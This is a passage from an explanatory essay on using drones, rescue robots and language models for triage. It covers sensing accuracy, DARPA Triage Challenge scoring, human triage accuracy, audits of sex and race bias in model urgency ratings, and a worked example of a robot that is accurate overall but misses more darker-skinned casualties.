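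A weaker test is to change only a fact that everyone agrees is irrelevant and check whether the ranking stays the same. This still relies on a moral standard, but almost nobody disputes that standard for race. For age, however, some serious triage principles take it into account and others prohibit doing so, so a ranking that changes with age may reflect a rule somebody chose.

### Sensing from a distance

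A drone can estimate a person's heart rate from video because skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat. Mösch, Barz and colleagues (2023), in *For Heart Rate Assessments from Drone Footage in Disaster Scenarios*, tested this outdoors with 18 volunteers and 36 recordings. The typical error was 14.3 beats a minute, so a heart beating 100 times a minute could easily be read as 86 or 114. Longo adds that the method failed altogether in a third of recordings, and that movement, exposure, blood, dirt and skin tone are among the things that affect it. The volunteers kept still and had clean skin, so the failure rate for people in a collapsed building is probably higher. The method would also fail more often on darker skin, which absorbs more light and gives the camera a weaker signal.

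A team preparing for the DARPA Triage Challenge, a contest for rescue robots, abandoned the method. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests on volunteers with fake wounds who moved, lay at different angles and covered their chests with their arms. A reading often took about 45 seconds, and the method often failed when the ground robot had no clear view of skin. The software had been trained mostly on videos in which the face was clearly visible. Radar worked better while a volunteer sat still, but movement could mask the heartbeat.

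Movement also causes errors in software that looks for signs of consciousness. Longo cites research in which slight movements and shifting clothes caused problems, so a jacket flapping in the wind might make an unconscious man look awake. That error is worse than a failed reading, because someone can go and check a man if the robot reports "no reading", but nobody has a reason to check one listed as awake. Longo therefore wants tests to measure average accuracy and also count missed people, unusable readings and errors that change someone's priority category.

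### The DARPA Triage Challenge

Teams in the challenge send drones and ground robots to find and assess simulated casualties. The 2025 event had two scenarios, which the University of Maryland's *UMD’s Team RoboScout Delivers Again* describes as a daytime air crash and a night-time assault on a convoy. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* gives the scores of nine teams, including these four:

| Team | Air crash, by day | Convoy, by night | Total |
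|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 536 | 192 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 383 | 247 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 | 279 | 546 |
| UAS-DTU | 109 | 278 | 387 |

Teams earned points for correctly identifying injuries and lost points for wrong reports, so the scores can't be read as percentages. DART won easily overall but came fourth at night, behind a team with barely a fifth of its daytime score. The overall ranking would therefore have been a poor guide for a fire service choosing a system for night work.

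Published studies can also leave out the worst failures. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) analyses two scenarios in which one team's robots ran stably and excludes a third, in which technical problems limited the data. Excluding it makes sense for studying the software, but a chief also needs to know how often the robots don't run at all.

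RoboScout won the DARPA Triage Challenge final and $1.5 million in November 2026. According to Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, the scenario was a tornado that had just hit an open-air market. Some of the 54 casualties were trapped in basements and collapsed buildings, some were slumped in cars, and others were walking around asking for help. The team used its own drones and three four-legged Spot robots.

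The final tested medics and machines together. DARPA gave 25 per cent of the score to finding casualties fast, 25 per cent to fast initial triage, 20 per cent to treating severely injured people before they "died", and 30 per cent to decisions about evacuation. Machines that worked autonomously for at least 60 per cent of the time earned a bonus of 15 points. The bonus suits an agency that wants to develop autonomy, but it could let a team beat another that had treated more casualties in time. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes earlier field tests, in fog and dust, that gave speed a similar weight. Reporting a severe bleed early enough to prevent a death earned four points, and reporting it later earned two.

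DARPA's scoring has no round for medics working without machines, so RoboScout's victory shows that its system was the best of those competing, but not whether a good crew alone would have done better.

### How accurate people are

People often make mistakes in triage too. In *The Ten Second Triage Tool*, a British field test, ambulance, police and fire crews sorted 37 simulated casualties. They put 80.3 per cent in the right category with a new quick method and 79.3 per cent with an existing one. With the new method, they gave 13.1 per cent too much priority and 6.2 per cent too little. First responders in *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* were right in 83.6 per cent of cases. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* reports 75.4 per cent accuracy in a German hospital exercise and cites earlier results of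 63.3 and 70.0 per cent.

So the standard to beat is roughly four in five correct, though accuracy varies a good deal with who does the sorting. In the British test, the fire crew got 26 of 37 right and one ambulance crew got 33. In two runs with the same method, all the services working together got 33 and 28 right. If the casualties were the same both times, the services must have sorted at least five of them differently.

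These figures don't transfer directly to robots. People in such exercises can touch casualties and talk to them, while a drone has to judge from the air. But crews may do worse in a real attack, because organisers can't reproduce its fear and confusion. The hospital study cites a mean triage time of 147 seconds per patient after the 2016 attack in Nice, more than twice as long as START allows.

### Predicting who needs help

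According to DARPA's *Transforming Combat Casualty Care*, current triage can't reliably predict who needs life-saving care first. In a separate part of the challenge, algorithms use records from real trauma centres to predict who will need a life-saving intervention. In 2025 the leading team, MSAI, scored 25.87 with expanded health records and 25.53 with vital signs alone, which suggests that most of the useful information was in the vital signs. This is encouraging for rescue work, where nobody has a victim's medical history, but drones and robots have had trouble measuring vital signs.

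A prediction can also be accurate about the wrong thing. Both audits of language models discussed below refer to an American algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, that used the cost of people's care as a proxy for how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. Even if it had predicted cost perfectly, it could have sent help to the wrong people.

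### Language models in the emergency department

Hospitals are trying out language models that read a patient's details and suggest one of five levels of urgency. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate adult patients described from the records of a Boston hospital, then rate them again with only each patient's sex and first name changed.

| Model | Ratings that changed | Female version less urgent, for each time the male version was | Ratings that differed with name, sex and age removed |
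|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

The last column makes the first harder to interpret. Without name, sex and age, the two versions of a patient should read the same, so any remaining differences in ratings are probably mostly random. Young and Matthews measured randomness directly only for Gemini-3-Flash, which changed 2 of 499 ratings when they repeated the same questions. Nemotron's 43.8 per cent may therefore have little to do with sex, but a model that inconsistent is unfit for triage either way.

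The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias, because random changes should disadvantage women and men about equally often. DeepSeek disadvantaged women 2.15 times as often as men. For chest pain, where a delay can kill, it rated the female version as less urgent 91 times and the male version 10 times. Gemini's bias against women appeared only from age 45 and was strongest after 65.

Rewording the instructions had large and often harmful effects. When Young and Matthews asked for step-by-step reasoning, all five models agreed less with the human triage ratings, and Gemini put 93 per cent of patients in the most urgent category. Asking GPT-4.1-Nano to be fair raised its share of changed ratings from 9.9 to 38.1 per cent. Removing name, sex and age worked very well for Gemini and only slightly reduced its agreement with the human ratings, but it did not make the other models reliable.

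Different tests of fairness can also give different results for the same model. Among patients DeepSeek rated equally urgent, the hospital had admitted women and men at rates within 1.3 percentage points of each other. By that test, DeepSeek treats the sexes alike, although it showed the strongest bias against women on another test. Young and Matthews cite a proof that, except in special cases, no system can satisfy several common definitions of fairness at once if the groups differ in how often they are seriously ill. Someone therefore has to make a moral choice about which definition matters.

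Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested for bias related to race and poverty. They gave ten open models descriptions of 352 children, then added one line, such as the child's ethnicity or the family's insurance. They told the models to ignore such facts.

| Model | Ratings changed by a line on race or language | By a line on income, insurance, neighbourhood or housing |
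|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with extra triage training | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53% | 57% |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | 72% | 71% |

Some of this is sensitivity to any extra line. Adding that the child was white changed 16 per cent of the standard Qwen model's ratings, and adding that the child was Black changed 19 per cent. Comparing opposite lines is more informative. Mentioning stable housing made the same model rate 18 per cent of children as less urgent, while mentioning homelessness made it rate 16 per cent as more urgent. That favours poorer children, but when beds are short, a child who moves up the queue without a medical reason pushes another one down.

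Extra training on triage cases helped more than model size or general medical training. The trained model still responded to new information, raising the urgency of every child when the added line described a seizure. But it rated about one child in ten as less urgent when the line described a busy night, when such a mistake would matter most. Aljohani and colleagues dropped another model, MedGemma-4B-PT, from the analysis because it gave the same answer five times in a row for fewer than 4 per cent of the children.

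The newest models in the two audits are Gemini-3-Flash and Nemotron-3-Super. Neither audit included the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. The audits also didn't test the effect of changing only a patient's age. Since the larger models were often less stable than the small trained one, a hospital would have to test each new model before relying on it.

Human triage is biased as well. Young and Matthews cite a study that matched similar cases and found that African American patients received less urgent ratings and waited longer than white ones. In another study they cite, white medical students and residents who held false beliefs about Black people's bodies underrated Black patients' pain. This bias can get into the notes given to a model. Both audits kept the medical description fixed, so they could not detect it. A model that passed both perfectly would still rank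 a patient too low if the nurse had understated the patient's pain.

Researchers also judge the models' accuracy against human ratings, so a model's score falls when it corrects a nurse's mistake and rises when it reproduces her prejudice. A model can never do better than the nurses by this measure, so it can't settle whether hospitals should delegate to the model. Researchers would need to compare people's and machines' assessments of the same patients, made with the same information, against the patients' later outcomes to settle that.

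### A more accurate robot that misses more people

Suppose a fire service has made this comparison between its own crews and a robot. Across many drills, 100 casualties were in immediate danger, 80 with lighter skin and 20 with darker skin. The robot relies partly on video to find a pulse.

| | Lighter skin (80) | Darker skin (20) | Everyone (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews recognise | 64 | 16 | 80 |
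| Robot recognises | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Crews miss | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Robot misses | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The robot misses four fewer people overall than a trained crew does, but twice as many people with darker skin. Its manufacturer could still truthfully advertise it as more accurate than the crew.

Having the chief herself choose whom to rescue, as the strict view requires, doesn't protect the eight people with darker skin. If the robot wrongly reports that a woman has no pulse, the chief may well go to someone else, and her choice will rest on the robot's error even though a human made it. She needs to know where the robot fails, and someone has to check those cases.

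Someone who favours control in advance would have the chief write an instruction to treat a missing pulse as unknown, much as the drone protocol uses violet for people who show no sign of life. But she will write it only if she has seen the two middle columns of the table. If the manufacturer gave her only the 84 per cent figure, she doesn't understand the machine well enough to answer for it, and the arrangement may fail the tracing condition.

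Handing uncertain cases to the crew prevents some of the errors. Suppose half of the robot's misses in each group are failed readings, which it passes to the crew, and the crew recognises three of the four in each group. The total falls to ten misses, five in each group, compared with twenty for the crews alone. People with darker skin are still slightly worse off than with the crews alone, because the robot's other errors are high-confidence readings that it doesn't pass on.

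Defenders of delegation must define "deciding well". If only the total number of people missed matters, the robot should replace the crews. But this would raise the risk of being missed from 20 to 40 per cent for residents with darker skin, so they have good reason to object. Making the robot equally bad for everyone would address the complaint of unfairness without helping anyone.

The service can do better than either column by having crews check the pulse wherever the video is unreliable. If crews did this for everyone with darker skin and left the rest to the robot, the crews and the robot would together recognise 88 people in time. A second sensor that doesn't depend on skin colour would be better still, because nobody would have to sort victims by race. If no crew can reach the building, even the residents the robot serves worst have reason to want it sent in.
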